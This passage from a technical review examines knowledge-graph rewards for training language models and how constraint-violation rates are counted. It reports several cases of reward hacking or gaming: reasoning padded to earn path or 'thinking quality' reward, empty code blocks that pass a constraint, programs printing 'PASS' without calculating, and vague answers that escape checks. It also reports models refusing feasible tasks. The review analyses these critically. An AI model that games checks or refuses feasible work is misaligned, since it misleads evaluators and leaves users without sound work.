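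The training set has 24,660 questions with paths of one to three hops. SFT used about 19,660 of them, and GRPO used the other 5,000. The test set, ICD-Bench, has 3,675 questions with paths of two to five hops, so the model was not trained on four- or five-hop questions. For comparison, the team trained another copy with SFT alone on all 24,660 questions.

The SFT model answered 75.95% of the test questions correctly, and the final model, which was also trained with GRPO, answered 83.62% correctly. On the hardest of five difficulty levels, the untrained model scored 19.9%, the SFT model 48.9% and the final model 56.8%. GRPO added 7.5 points over SFT on four-hop questions and 11.1 points on five-hop questions, where the final model reached 89.3%, its highest accuracy at any hop length.

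Kansal and Jha interpret the five-hop result as evidence that the model learned to combine facts, but the other figures make this less certain. The gain at four hops, which is also an unseen length, is no larger than the overall gain of 7.7 points. The SFT model also did better at five hops (about 78%) than overall, so longer paths don't seem to make these questions harder.

One of the paper's sample questions suggests why. A 17-year-old with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, is losing muscle during chemotherapy, and the correct answer is that some anabolic steroids can cause birth defects. The knowledge-graph path behind the question runs through brain tumours, the drug hydroxycarbamide and pregnancy to oxandrolone, an anabolic steroid. The model answers correctly without mentioning brain tumours or hydroxycarbamide, because the link between steroids and pregnancy is enough. The question is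 therefore counted as five hops but can be answered in about one. The model also wrongly describes the 17-year-old as "not yet of childbearing age" in its reasoning, and checking its final answer against the answer key cannot reveal that error.

The 14B model outperformed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two general models from late 2025, on the longer paths. QwQ-Med-3, a 32B medical model trained on similar questions, is the fairer comparison, since the general models weren't trained on questions from this graph. On the hardest level, the 14B model scored 59.1% against QwQ-Med-3's 49.7%, with each taking a majority vote over 16 answers. On the easiest level, it scored lower, at 94.2% against 96.8%.

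Shuffling the wrong options lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points for the final model and 1.0 for the SFT model, so this robustness doesn't come from the path reward. The test also left the correct answer in its original position, so it could not detect a preference for a particular letter.

### What the reward pays for

The reward adds a score for the final answer to a score for the reasoning:

$$R = B + \phi \, \min(1.2\,c + 0.3\,m,\; 1.5)$$

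- $B$ is 0.1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.
- $c$ is coverage, the share of the path's entities that the reasoning names.
- $m$ is 1 if the reasoning names at least two of them, and 0 otherwise.
- $\phi$ is a factor that shrinks the path score when the text repeats itself. On the project's website, *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, it multiplies only this part.

Suppose a patient with diabetes takes metoclopramide for gastroparesis (slow emptying of the stomach) and develops involuntary movements of the face. The path joins diabetes, gastroparesis, metoclopramide and tardive dyskinesia (a movement disorder that the drug can cause). One answer repeats the details of the case and wrongly concludes that the patient has had a stroke. It names three of the four entities, so it earns −1 + 1.2 × 0.75 + 0.3 = 0.2 before the repetition factor. Another answer correctly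 blames "the stomach medicine" but names none of the entities, so it earns 0.1.

The wrong answer scores higher even though all its matching words came from the question. It would no longer score higher if $\phi$ fell below about 0.92. When two answers have equal path scores, the right one always gets a reward 1.1 higher, so the reward favours correct answers, but a difference in wording can outweigh that advantage.

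Kansal and Jha sampled only two answers per question, so GRPO's usual formula gives the answer with the higher reward an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the difference in reward. In the example, training would reinforce the stroke diagnosis and discourage the correct answer at full strength.

When both answers are right or both are wrong, their path scores alone determine which one training discourages. If a model answers 71% of questions correctly, both answers are right about half the time and both are wrong about 8% of the time, so the path score decides at least 58% of the comparisons.

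The formula also ignores relations, so "metoclopramide causes gastroparesis" and "metoclopramide treats gastroparesis" receive the same credit. In a welding version, a model could name current, travel speed and heat input, miscalculate the heat input as 1,200 J/mm instead of 630, and still get the full path score.

Kansal and Jha include safeguards against empty name-dropping, but two of them do little. The two-match requirement applies only to a bonus, since a single match still earns credit for coverage. The formula also counts words, so "tardive dyskinesia" alone might meet the requirement. The cap of 1.5 never takes effect, because full coverage plus the bonus comes to exactly 1.5. The other safeguards are the repetition factor and the penalty for wrong answers.

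They tried and rejected two other rewards. One scored "thinking quality", giving 50% of the credit for reasoning longer than 20 characters, 30% for words such as "first" and "therefore", and 20% for numbered lists. The model learned to earn these points with reasoning that was of little use. The other reward measured word overlap with a stronger model's reasoning, which they believed encouraged the model to imitate the stronger model's style.

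*Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (Stephen and Jha, 2026), a later project from the same laboratory, fixed the main weakness of the path reward. Its reward gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and adds up to 0.8 for the path only if the answer is right. It also subtracts up to 1 for excessive length, because models tended to write ever longer answers that happened to mention the path's words. The table compares the two rewards before any penalty for repetition or length.

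| Answer to a question with four path entities | Kansal and Jha | Stephen and Jha |
|---|---|---|
| Right, names all four | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Right, names three | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Right, names none | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Wrong, names three | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Wrong, names all four | 0.5 | −1.0 |

Under the newer reward, a wrong answer can no longer score higher than a correct one, but a correct answer with false reasoning still gets the path bonus if it contains the right words.

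### How much the path adds

Kansal and Jha compared several rewards on an 8B model, always starting GRPO after SFT:

| Reward in the GRPO stage | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 70.9% |
| Path only | 79.3% |
| Correct answer only, 1 or 0 | 79.5% |
| Correct answer only, with a penalty for wrong answers | 79.5% |
| Path and correct answer, 1 or 0 | 68.0% |
| Path and correct answer, with a penalty for wrong answers | 82.2% |
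| All rewards together | 55.2% |

Rewarding correct answers alone produced 8.7 of the 11.3 points gained over SFT. The path reward added at most 2.7 points. The paper doesn't break these results down by hop length, so they don't show whether the path reward is what helps on long chains.

Even the 2.7-point gain from the path is uncertain. In GRPO, only the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer matters. That difference is 1.0 with rewards of 1 and 0, and 1.1 with rewards of 0.1 and −1, so the two schemes should train almost the same model. They did without the path, but accuracy differed by 14 points with it. The printed formulas can't explain that gap, which suggests unstable training or an unreported difference between the runs. Either could also have produced the 2.7-point gain.

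Without SFT beforehand, adding the path to the correct-answer reward lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 3.3 points at all three training sizes. SFT used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, while GRPO updated the whole model. When GRPO was restricted to the LoRA weights, the 8B model scored 66.8%, below SFT alone. Some of the benefit may therefore come from updating more weights. Running SFT on the whole model would test this.

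The recipe as a whole does seem to work on other graphs. *One Hop Closer to Chemistry Superintelligence* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, applied it to a graph of 53,226 chemical entities. Training a 7B model on one- and two-hop questions raised its score on three-hop questions from 38.8% to 52.1% after SFT and 70.4% after GRPO. The reward again combined correctness with path overlap, so it is unknown how much of this gain came from rewarding path overlap.

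A useful control would reward the model for naming entities from an unrelated path, much as Lilienthal and colleagues tested their attention reward with random image patches. If this worked as well as rewarding entities from the correct path, the benefit would have to come from something other than the facts along the correct path.

### Paths as preference pairs

A graph can also supply both sides of a preference pair. In *KARMA*, Choi, Jeong and Park (2026) collect paths that share a start, an end and a sequence of relations, and write each one out using the same template. In their example, four statements connect an artery to a signalling process in cells. All four pass through migraine and a receptor called HTR2A, and differ only in the migraine drug. The preferred statement names ergotamine, and the rejected ones name cyproheptadine, methylergometrine and cyclobenzaprine.

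A program ranks the paths by how often their middle entities occur in the group. If three paths have the middle entities (a, c), (a, d) and (b, c), then a and c each occur twice. The first path scores 4 and the others 3, so the first becomes the preferred answer. This measures how well connected a path is, not whether it is true. All the candidates come from the graph, so a rejected statement can be as valid as the preferred one according to the graph. GPT-4 picked the same path as the program in 74.8% of 10,000 groups, compared with 25% by chance. In 40.9% of the disagreements, however, its explanation referred to an entity from a candidate it had not chosen.

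Because the statements share most of their text, the method applies the preference only to the entities that differ. For each such pair, the loss is

$$\left(r(e_w) - r(e_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

where $e_w$ is the preferred entity, $e_l$ the rejected one, and $r$ the log-ratio to the reference model, averaged over the entity's tokens. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the target difference is 5. Unlike the DPO loss, this one rises again if the difference overshoots its target. Two smaller terms raise the probability of the preferred entities and of the template text.

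The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a million groups in each of three fields, then tested it without access to the graph on 11 existing benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy in each field.

| Training | Biomedicine | Computer science | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 39.7% | 27.0% |
| SFT on open instruction data | 47.5% | 46.8% | 28.2% |
| SFT on KARMA's preferred statements | 30.2% | 33.4% | 22.4% |
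| DPO on KARMA's pairs | not reported | 40.1% | 32.2% |
| KARMA's own loss | 59.3% | 48.4% | 34.3% |

Text generated from a knowledge graph can be poor training data. SFT on the preferred statements lowered the model's scores on 8 of the 11 benchmarks. On PubMedQA, where the answer is yes, no or maybe, it scored 22.9%, which is worse than random guessing. Choi and colleagues attribute the decline to training on text that repeats a few templates, which can make a model copy the format and forget what it knew.

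The gains in biomedicine are the largest but also the least certain, because the team tuned the weights of the three loss terms on three of the reported biomedical benchmarks. They tried 27 combinations, 13 of which scored below the untrained model on those benchmarks. They then used the chosen weights unchanged for computer science and chemistry, so the smaller gains there are a fairer test of the loss.

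They are weaker evidence about facts, though. The graphs for computer science and chemistry only record which papers cite which. The model can't have learned chains of chemical reasoning from those relations, because they don't state which compounds react with each other. In biomedicine, where the relations do state facts, the choice of path mattered a great deal. Random paths gave an average of 42.8%, below the untrained model. But the loss weights had been tuned with the selected paths, which put the random ones at a disadvantage.

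### Lessons from 12,000 court cases

In *Knowledge Graph-Assisted LLM Post-Training for Enhanced Legal Reasoning*, Song, Bonifazi and colleagues (2026) built a graph of how courts reason. They used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to extract facts, legal issues, rules, precedents and conclusions, and the relations between them, from about 12,000 American cases. For example, a rule *applies to* a fact and *addresses* an issue.

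The graph then supplied two kinds of training data. The 13,500 SFT examples train the model to read the facts and write the issue, the applicable rules and an explanation. Claude wrote the target explanations. The 5,300 preference pairs train the model to choose the right rules for a given issue. One pair asks whether a defendant gave up the right to appeal by paying a judgment. The preferred answer is that such a payment is involuntary and leaves the right intact. The rejected answer includes a ban on certain fees based on land value, which fits the facts of the case but not the question. Training on this pair teaches the model to match a rule to the issue as well as to the topic.

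The team trained three models with SFT and then DPO, and tested them on five existing legal benchmarks (scores out of 100):

| Benchmark | Qwen3 30B | Nemotron 49B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexGLUE (mainly classification) | 57.9 → 61.6 | 57.0 → 62.5 | 65.0 → 67.2 |
| COLIEE (finding and applying law) | 56.6 → 61.1 | 49.4 → 54.2 | 57.0 → 60.7 |
| δ-Stance (support or contradiction) | 45.5 → 43.7 | 33.9 → 40.9 | 48.8 → 50.1 |
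| LegalBench (mixed tasks) | 74.1 → 75.4 | 74.2 → 76.4 | 78.0 → 79.3 |
| SuperGPQA (law questions) | 42.4 → 42.5 | 37.7 → 38.0 | 40.3 → 43.8 |

The gains are modest but widespread, and none of these tests came from the graph, so the models can't have improved merely by learning patterns specific to it. Some of the improvement may come from following format instructions better. On LexGLUE, the share of Qwen3's answers that broke the instructions, for instance by inventing a label, fell from 5.7% to 2.1%, which could account for much of its 3.7-point gain. But Llama also improved on LexGLUE, even though its format errors rose slightly.

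The study did not include a model trained on the same cases without the graph, so Claude's explanations and the court material might have helped just as much in ordinary prose.

### When the graph is wrong or incomplete

Gaps in a knowledge graph make a checker overlook violations, but they also make a training program penalise correct answers if it treats everything outside the graph as wrong. This was a danger in the legal study, where experts who reviewed 18 cases found that the graph had missed 27% of the rules and 37% of the legal issues. If the team had rejected every rule with no link to an issue, it would have trained the models against some applicable law. Song and colleagues therefore had Claude examine each unlinked rule, and used as rejected answers only those it classified as inapplicable.

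Errors also accumulate along a path. The experts judged 8% of the legal graph's relations to be wrong. If errors at that rate were independent, a three-hop path would be error-free 78% of the time and a five-hop path only 66%. Longer paths therefore make more ambitious but less reliable lessons. The error rate also depends on the extraction model. The experts rejected 41% of relations in a version of the graph built with Llama 3.1 405B.

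Even if every fact is right, the stored path may be only one of several good explanations. Porosity in a weld can come from dirty metal or poor gas coverage. If the path contains only the first cause, a model that correctly discusses the second gets no reward for its reasoning. *Explore-on-Graph* (2026), which also rewards a model for stating the steps of a path, searches for all short connections between the question and the answer when a data set provides no path. *Reward on Path* (2026) learns from correct answers which connections are useful. Replacing the shortest paths in an existing system's training data with its highest-scoring paths raised F1 by 5.4 and 4.1 points on two question-answering benchmarks. *RLKGF* (2025) rewards a medical answer according to how strongly the graph connects its entities to those in the question, so it doesn't have to choose a single path. It improved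 diagnosis more than feedback from an AI judge did.

When training and test questions come from the same graph, accuracy can rise because the model has learned the graph's mistakes. For example, if the graph's rule about using alternating current for aluminium were not limited to TIG welding, the answer key for a question about MIG welding would wrongly list alternating current. Both training and the test would then penalise a model for correctly choosing direct current.

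Kansal and Jha checked for a different problem, the model memorising paths from its training set. Only 1% of their test questions contain a three-fact chain from the training set. Accuracy was 78.4% on those questions and 82.0% on questions that share no facts with the training set. This is good evidence against simple copying, but it doesn't show whether the shared graph is correct.

Developers can clean the graph before training. Stephen and Jha had two language models review 8,000 facts that a third had extracted from a neuroscience textbook, and kept only the facts both approved, discarding 1,843. They also dropped paths whose two ends already had a direct link, which removes some shortcuts like the one in the steroid question. In *Repair Before Reinforce*, Fonseka and Jha (2026) tested a model on single facts after SFT. A judge model then separated gaps in the model's knowledge from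 faulty facts, and they trained the model on the facts it lacked and removed or set aside the faulty ones. On graphs for diabetes and gastroparesis, GRPO produced larger and steadier gains after this repair.

The repaired models answered every remaining one-hop question correctly, but the repair had also removed some questions. If the judge mistakes a true but unfamiliar fact for an error, the score rises and the model never learns the fact. In engineering, simulation or measurement could settle some of these cases without relying on another language model's knowledge.

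## How are violations counted, and what can the rate hide?

A violation rate depends on what the evaluators count as a violation and what they divide by. Changing either can lower the rate even if the model has learned nothing, just as dropping hard questions from a test raises the score. Published studies differ on both, and often leave out details readers need to compare them.

### One set of answers, several rates

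Suppose a model answers each of five questions about TIG welding of aluminium twice. Answers 1 and 2 are to the first question, 3 and 4 to the second, and so on. A checker applies three rules: the current must be between 5 and 500 A, it must be alternating current, and the stated heat input must match the formula. The evaluators give each violation a severity from 0 to 1.

| Answers | Rules the checker can apply | Violations (severity) |
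|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 each | None |
| 5 | 3 | Heat input 5% too low (0.1) |
| 6 | 3 | 510 A (0.5) |
| 7 | 3 | 600 A (0.5), direct current (1), more heat than the arc supplies (1) |
| 8 | 1 | None, but the answer gives only the amperage |
| 9, 10 | 0 | None, because the answers only advise "suitable settings" |

These ten answers yield at least eight violation rates:

| What the evaluators count | Result |
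|---|---|
| Answers with a violation, out of all ten | 3/10 = 30% |
| The same, leaving out answers with nothing to check | 3/8 = 38% |
| The same, counting answers with nothing to check as failures | 5/10 = 50% |
| Violations per rule applied | 5/22 = 23% |
| Violations per rule that could have applied | 5/30 = 17% |
| Answers with a critical violation (severity 1) | 1/10 = 10% |
| Questions on which the first attempt has a violation | 2/5 = 40% |
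| Questions on which both attempts have a violation | 1/5 = 20% |

Someone who will act on a whole answer needs the violation rate per answer, because one wrong setting can ruin a weld. Kulkarni and colleagues report PKG-DPO's violations this way. A separate rate for each constraint is more useful to a developer who wants to know which rule the model has not learned. Averaging those rates gives a much lower figure than the rate per answer and can hide which constraints the model violates.

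*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026) reports such an average. Each of 247 programs had to meet six constraints, such as limits on which libraries it could use, and 47 of the 1,482 checks (3.2%) failed. One constraint failed in 26 programs, so between 26 and 47 programs (10.5% to 19%) broke at least one constraint. Two styling constraints, each on a single task, account for 36 of the failures. One failed in 17 of 21 programs and the other in 19 of 21.

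A severity-weighted penalty adds up the severity scores of the violations. In the welding example the total is 3.1, of which answer 7 contributes 2.5, and the average is 0.31 per answer. PKG-DPO's training loss includes such a sum, with a weight and a severity for each violation, but the paper doesn't list the values. The values matter because ten trivial errors at 0.1 each add as much to the penalty as one critical error.

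The number of attempts can change a rate even more. The trained CodeLlama in the building study by Jiang and colleagues produced a running program 53.1% of the time with one attempt and 91.4% with five. The higher figure applies if an engineer can run all five and recognise a good one, but a user who receives a single answer gets the first-attempt rate. Repeated use increases the risk of encountering a rare but dangerous error. If a model violates a constraint in 6.3% of answers, the chance that at least one of five independent answers does so is 28%.

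Evaluators also have to decide whether to count violations in trial designs. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) lets agents test engineering designs before submitting them. GPT-6 Astra received error diagnostics on 148 trial designs, yet its final submissions were eligible on all 16 tasks. Including the trials in the rate would have penalised the agent for checking its work.

### Answers with nothing to check

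In the welding example, a model could lower its violation rate from 30% to zero by replacing answers 5, 6 and 7 with advice to choose suitable settings. Excluding answers with nothing to check would not reveal this change, because the rate among the other five answers is also zero. Counting answers with nothing to check as failures would reveal it, because the failure rate would stay at 50%. The number of rules applied would also fall from 22 to 13.

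But some answers don't need numbers. An explanation of why aluminium needs cleaning, for example, doesn't have to state a current. So before evaluators see any answers, they need to decide which constraints each question calls for. The constraint labels in the EngIntervene benchmark, about three per question, could be a starting point.

Models do find this kind of shortcut. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 kinds of constraint, mostly about form, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a forbidden letter. One constraint required blocks of code, and 82.4% of the responses that passed it contained empty blocks. The share ranged from 50.7% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. In an engineering report, the equivalent would be a heading for the heat-input calculation with nothing under it.

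PKG-DPO scored 78.9% on coverage of the knowledge graph, against 42.1% for plain DPO. It seems to write about more of the relevant physics, so its low violation rate probably doesn't come from saying less. But it scored only 73.1% on the accuracy of its parameters, equations and values. If this means about 27% of them were wrong, errors were far more common than the violation rate of 6.3% suggests. The rate can miss errors because an answer can easily contain a wrong number that no stored rule covers.

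When evaluators count errors per claim, a model can also improve its score by adding safe statements. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a model trained only to raise the share of its claims that are true. That share rose by 24.7 percentage points, and the answers became more detailed. But a judge preferred them to the original model's answers in only 43.5% of comparisons, partly because some of the added facts were less relevant. When training also rewarded relevance, the share still rose by 23.1 points, and the judge preferred the trained model's answers in 54.4% of comparisons.

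### Meeting every constraint at once

Suppose that all 15 formal constraints in PKG-DPO's graph apply to an answer, that a model meets each one 95% of the time, and that the failures are independent. The chance that an answer meets all of them is

$$0.95^{15} \approx 0.46$$

More than half the answers break at least one of the 15 constraints, even though the average compliance rate per constraint is 95%. For 95% of answers to meet all 15, the model would have to meet each constraint about 99.7% of the time.

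This result assumes that failures are independent, and it depends heavily on that assumption. With the same 95% average per constraint, the share of answers that comply fully can range from 25%, if no answer contains more than one failure, to 95%, if all the failures fall in the same answers.

The same arithmetic can make a violation rate look small when violations are counted per check instead of per answer. If all 15 constraints applied to each of PKG-DPO's answers and the failures were independent, violations in 6.3% of answers would correspond to failures in about 0.4% of checks.

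Vasileva measured this effect by giving models between 1 and 12 constraints at once and checking each with a program. For $m$ prompts with $k$ constraints each, let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if the answer to prompt $i$ meets constraint $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The two compliance rates are

$$\text{per constraint} = \frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij}, \qquad \text{joint} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij}$$

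The product of the per-constraint scores is 1 only if the answer meets every constraint. When given one constraint, the models met it 70.7% of the time. With eight, they met each constraint 40.7% of the time on average but met all eight in only 5.7% of answers. The share of answers that met every constraint fell below half at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

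Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent. The average correlation between two constraints' results was 0.067, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always pass or fail together. Yet if failures were independent, an average pass rate of 40.7% would suggest a joint rate of about 0.08% for eight constraints, far below the 5.7% that the models achieved. Much of the gap probably comes from averaging over models and constraints of very different difficulty. Suppose one model meets each constraint 90% of the time and another 10%, with independent failures. Their average is 50%, which suggests a joint rate of 0.4% for eight constraints, but the real joint rate is 21.5%, nearly all of it from the better model. Readers can't reconstruct joint compliance from a published average, so evaluators have to count it directly.

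Some constraints tend to fail together. Two that both depend on the number of sentences had a correlation of about 0.5, because a wrong count breaks both. Engineering constraints often share quantities too, so they may be less independent than those in this test. For example, a wrong travel speed can make the heat-input calculation wrong and also violate a limit in the welding procedure.

The two rates can also rank models differently. Llama 3.1 405B met more of the individual constraints overall than Gemini 3.1 Pro (46.4% versus 42.1%), but Gemini's failures were concentrated in fewer answers, so 39.4% of its answers were fully compliant, compared with only 12.4% of Llama's.

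Partial credit can also mislead, because a design with 96% of the required strength still violates the code. On a constraint about using unique words, the average partial score was 78.6%, but only 28.4% of answers passed. Partial scores can still be useful as training rewards, as in the OrcaFlex study.

For three models, taking the best of five answers raised joint compliance by at most 22 to 24 points. The expected gain would have been 51 to 54 points if the attempts had failed independently. The five answers differed, but they often failed in the same way.

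Some recorded failures had little to do with the constraints. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when its output limit was raised from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, presumably because fewer answers were cut off. In about half of their failures, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused tasks that were possible. An engineer would want to see refusals and unfinished answers separately from wrong advice.

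### Compliance and accuracy

An answer can satisfy every checked constraint and still be wrong. Baxi (2025), in *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy*, scored compliance and accuracy separately. Models had to explain concepts such as photosynthesis in exactly 35 words, and three judge models rated each explanation for length and accuracy. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.19. Baxi interprets this as independence, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.40, which does not rule out a moderate correlation.

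The judges agreed far more on compliance (0.90, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than on accuracy (0.25). Inconsistent accuracy ratings would weaken any correlation with accuracy, so the low correlation may partly reflect the judges' disagreement.

Baxi's other numbers need caution because they conflict. For medium-length prompts, one part of the paper reports an average compliance score of 6.54 out of 10, while another reports 0.08 to 0.29 out of 1. The text also calls a 24-word answer nearly perfect, though it would score 4 or 5 out of 10 under the scoring guide and a program could have counted its words exactly.

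Engineering benchmarks can report invalid designs separately from valid designs that perform poorly. *PhysDesignBench* distinguishes invalid designs, valid designs that miss their performance targets, and designs that pass. Across 11 combinations of model and agent software, 70 of 176 final submissions were invalid or ineligible. A single pass rate would count both these and the valid designs that missed their targets as failures.

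Whether an output counts as "valid" depends on the checker. In *HWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for circuit-board design, six models passed 71.8% of static checks, which examine how the components connect. When the evaluators simulated the circuits, the pass rate fell to 58.7%.

### How much of a difference could be chance

A reader can test the gap between PKG-DPO's 6.3% violation rate and KG-DPO's 7.6% only by assuming a number of test answers. With 1,000 independent answers per model, the standard error of the difference would be

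$$\sqrt{\frac{0.063 \times 0.937}{1000} + \frac{0.076 \times 0.924}{1000}} \approx 0.0114$$

The difference of 1.3 percentage points is then about 1.1 standard errors. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9 points in KG-DPO's favour to 3.5 points in PKG-DPO's, so such a test could not show which model is better. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size at the 5% significance level would require about 6,000 answers per model.

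The improvement over plain DPO, from 23.4% to 6.3%, is much harder to attribute to chance. The difference would be 11 standard errors with 1,000 answers per model and 3.5 with 100. Out of 1,000 answers each, 14 from PKG-DPO and 12 from KG-DPO would contain critical violations. Kulkarni and colleagues call that difference marginal and "within acceptable variance", but they report no variance for either comparison.

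A smaller test can be enough if both models answer the same questions and the evaluators publish the result for each question. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, PKG-DPO violates a constraint on 63 and KG-DPO on 76, and that both models fail on 50 of the same questions. The models then differ on 39 questions, with PKG-DPO alone failing 13 and KG-DPO alone failing 26. That split is about 2.1 standard errors from an even one, which is just significant. If the models never failed on the same question, the split would be only 1.1 standard errors from even. The totals are the same in both cases, so a reader needs the individual results to know which case applies.

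A model that commits no critical violations in 1,000 test answers could still have a true rate of about 0.3%, and one that commits none in 100 could have a true rate of about 3%. These figures account only for uncertainty from the choice of test questions. Retraining the model with a different random seed might change the rate further.

### Errors by the checker

A larger test doesn't help if the checker is wrong. Let $v$ be the true violation rate, $s$ the share of violations that the checker catches, and $f$ the share of sound answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

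$$q = s\,v + f\,(1 - v)$$

If 5% of answers contain a violation, and the checker catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of sound answers, the measured violation rate is 6.4%. About 30% of the flagged answers are false alarms. With the same checker, a model that never broke a rule would have a measured rate of 2%. Two models' measured rates could differ by 1.3 points only because the checker makes more errors on one model's phrasing.

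Tang's programs show that such errors can be common. The automatic checker first flagged 73 failures, but only 47 remained after its rules were corrected, so more than a third were false alarms. Some were flagged because a forbidden keyword appeared in a comment, which does not affect how the program runs. The audit also covered 30 randomly chosen passes, which matters because auditing failures alone can only lower the violation rate.

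Another error came from a fault in the platform rather than from the rules. An early comparison showed a 33-point difference in compliance between two models, but the fault had made all 18 output files from one model identical, even across different tasks. In valid runs, the models differed by about two points. When a language model audited the programs instead, it was too lenient in 29 cases and too strict in 11.

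### A judge that knows the expected answer

PKG-DPO's evaluation includes a language model judge, whose prompt Kulkarni and colleagues publish. The judge rates two answers on five technical criteria and chooses the better one. But the prompt already contains each answer's earlier score, the difference between the scores, and the reason for the preference. It always puts the preferred answer first.

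In all three published examples, the average of the five ratings equals the score in the prompt. The judge may have copied the scores, or the scores may have been calculated from those ratings. In either case, the ratings would not be an independent check on the scores.

Experiments on other tasks suggest that this kind of information influences judges. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that the score attached to a reference answer substantially changed the scores judges gave. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate sets of story constraints. The models gave higher ratings to sets labelled as their own and lower ratings to sets labelled as another model's, whether or not the labels were true. Without labels, they did not favour their own work.

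Examples in a judge's prompt can have a similar effect. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, kept a set of answers about videos fixed and changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" among the judge's examples. That change alone could inflate the scores enough to look like an improvement.

It is unclear which of PKG-DPO's results came from the judge. The evaluation also used human experts and automatic checks against the graph, so the 6.3% violation rate may not depend on the judge. The problem mainly affects any quality scores that came from the judge. Hiding the earlier scores and reasons from the judge and randomizing the order of the answers would remove the problem.

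A blind judge can still miss a physical error. The laser-welding answer that scored 20 out of 20 attributes the open keyhole to a radiation pressure of 0.1 to 1.0 MPa, but light exerts far too little pressure to hold it open. *Toward Stabilizing the Keyhole in Laser Spot Welding of Aluminum* (SaediArdahaei and Pham, 2024) explains that the recoil of evaporating metal opens the keyhole, while surface tension tends to close it. *Interaction Mechanism of Arc, Keyhole, and Weld Pool*, a welding review, also identifies recoil pressure as the main driving force in laser and electron-beam welding.

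A formula in *Laser powder-bed fusion additive manufacturing* (2015) gives a recoil pressure of about 54 kPa for stainless steel at its boiling point, and the pressure rises steeply at higher temperatures. The lower end of the answer's range is therefore plausible for vapour recoil. Absorbed light at $10^7$ W/cm² exerts 330 Pa, which is about 160 times smaller than the recoil pressure at boiling. A checker that only tested whether the pressure was in a reasonable range could accept the answer even though it gives the wrong cause.

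### A program that declares itself compliant

The building benchmark checks compliance by searching a program's output for words such as "pass", with some allowance for negative statements. A program could therefore pass by printing "Drift check: PASS" without calculating the drift (the sideways movement between storeys), or after calculating it correctly for the wrong building.

The results suggest that this happens. After training, at least one of Seed-Coder-8B's five programs declared compliance for 92.2% of buildings, but at least one had the right period for only 73.8%. If both figures describe the same programs, for at least 18% of buildings a program declared compliance although none of the five had the right period. Training raised the model's compliance score from 3.4% to 92.2%. Some of that gain may come from learning to print the conclusion, since the training examples include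 complete programs with a validation step.

The benchmark's combined score should catch these cases, because it also requires the right period. But in all three trained models, the combined score is higher than the score for the period alone. If both scores come from the same programs, this is impossible in any single run and therefore in the average, so random variation can't explain it. Jiang and colleagues may have scored the two columns on different runs or with different tolerances, or the scoring code may contain an error. None of the 16 models without this training shows the same inconsistency. A two-point discrepancy is far too small to explain the improvement from below 1% to about 70%, but the exact scores are unreliable.

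The reference periods are also somewhat uncertain. For the test buildings, they come from empirical formulas that estimate the period from a few general features of a building, whereas the reinforcement-learning data used finite-element analysis. A careful simulation can therefore give a different value without being wrong. The benchmark's 30% tolerance allows for this, but it also lets some real errors pass.

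*Vibe Building* (2026) tests agents that design structures. When a language model judged the designs in place of an external calculation, most of the designs it accepted were false positives, and using a stronger judge did not solve the problem. The paper recommends that benchmarks score certificates, meaning results from an external check, instead of an agent's own claims. The paper's best system achieved certified success on fewer than half of the tasks.

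### What to report with a compliance rate

A sound report starts by listing the constraints, how many answers each one applied to, and how often those answers violated it. The main rate should be the share of first attempts that satisfy every applicable constraint. The report should list critical violations separately, using a definition the evaluators fixed in advance. For numerical limits, the size of each excess is also useful. Heat inputs of 2.01 and 4.0 kJ/mm both exceed a limit of 2.0 kJ/mm, but they call for different responses.

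Answers that omit a required quantity need their own category, as do refusals and unfinished answers. For an invented welding model, the result on 1,000 questions might be:

| Outcome of the first answer | Answers |
|---|---|
| Addresses every required constraint and meets them all | 840 |
| Breaks at least one constraint | 63, of which 14 critical |
| Breaks none, but omits a required quantity | 90 |
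| Refusal or unfinished answer | 7 |

The violation rate is 6.3% (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 8.0%), but only 84% of the answers are complete and compliant. Experts who don't know which model wrote each answer should also check how many of those 840 answers are technically correct.

Evaluators should publish the result for every question, so that others can compare two models on the same questions. They should also publish the settings that affect the outcome, such as the limit on answer length. They should have people check a random sample of both passes and failures, and report how often the checker wrongly passed an answer and how often it wrongly failed one. If the checker is a language model, they should also publish its full prompt, because readers could not otherwise tell whether it contained the expected scores.

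## What does compliance cost in preference performance?

Making a model comply with a rule need not reduce its preference performance. If the answers people prefer comply at least as well as the ones they reject, learning the preference also teaches the rule. A trade-off arises only from conflict pairs, where the preferred answer complies less well than the rejected one, as when people prefer five tidy paragraphs with an impossible heat input to a terse line with the right figure.

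In *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, published in November 2026, Ping Liu and Yan Yan work out when such pairs make a whole data set harmful. They use the term "constraint drift" for the resulting rise in violations or cost. Their experiments cover answer length, correctness and safety, but not physical or engineering rules.

### Pressure and repair

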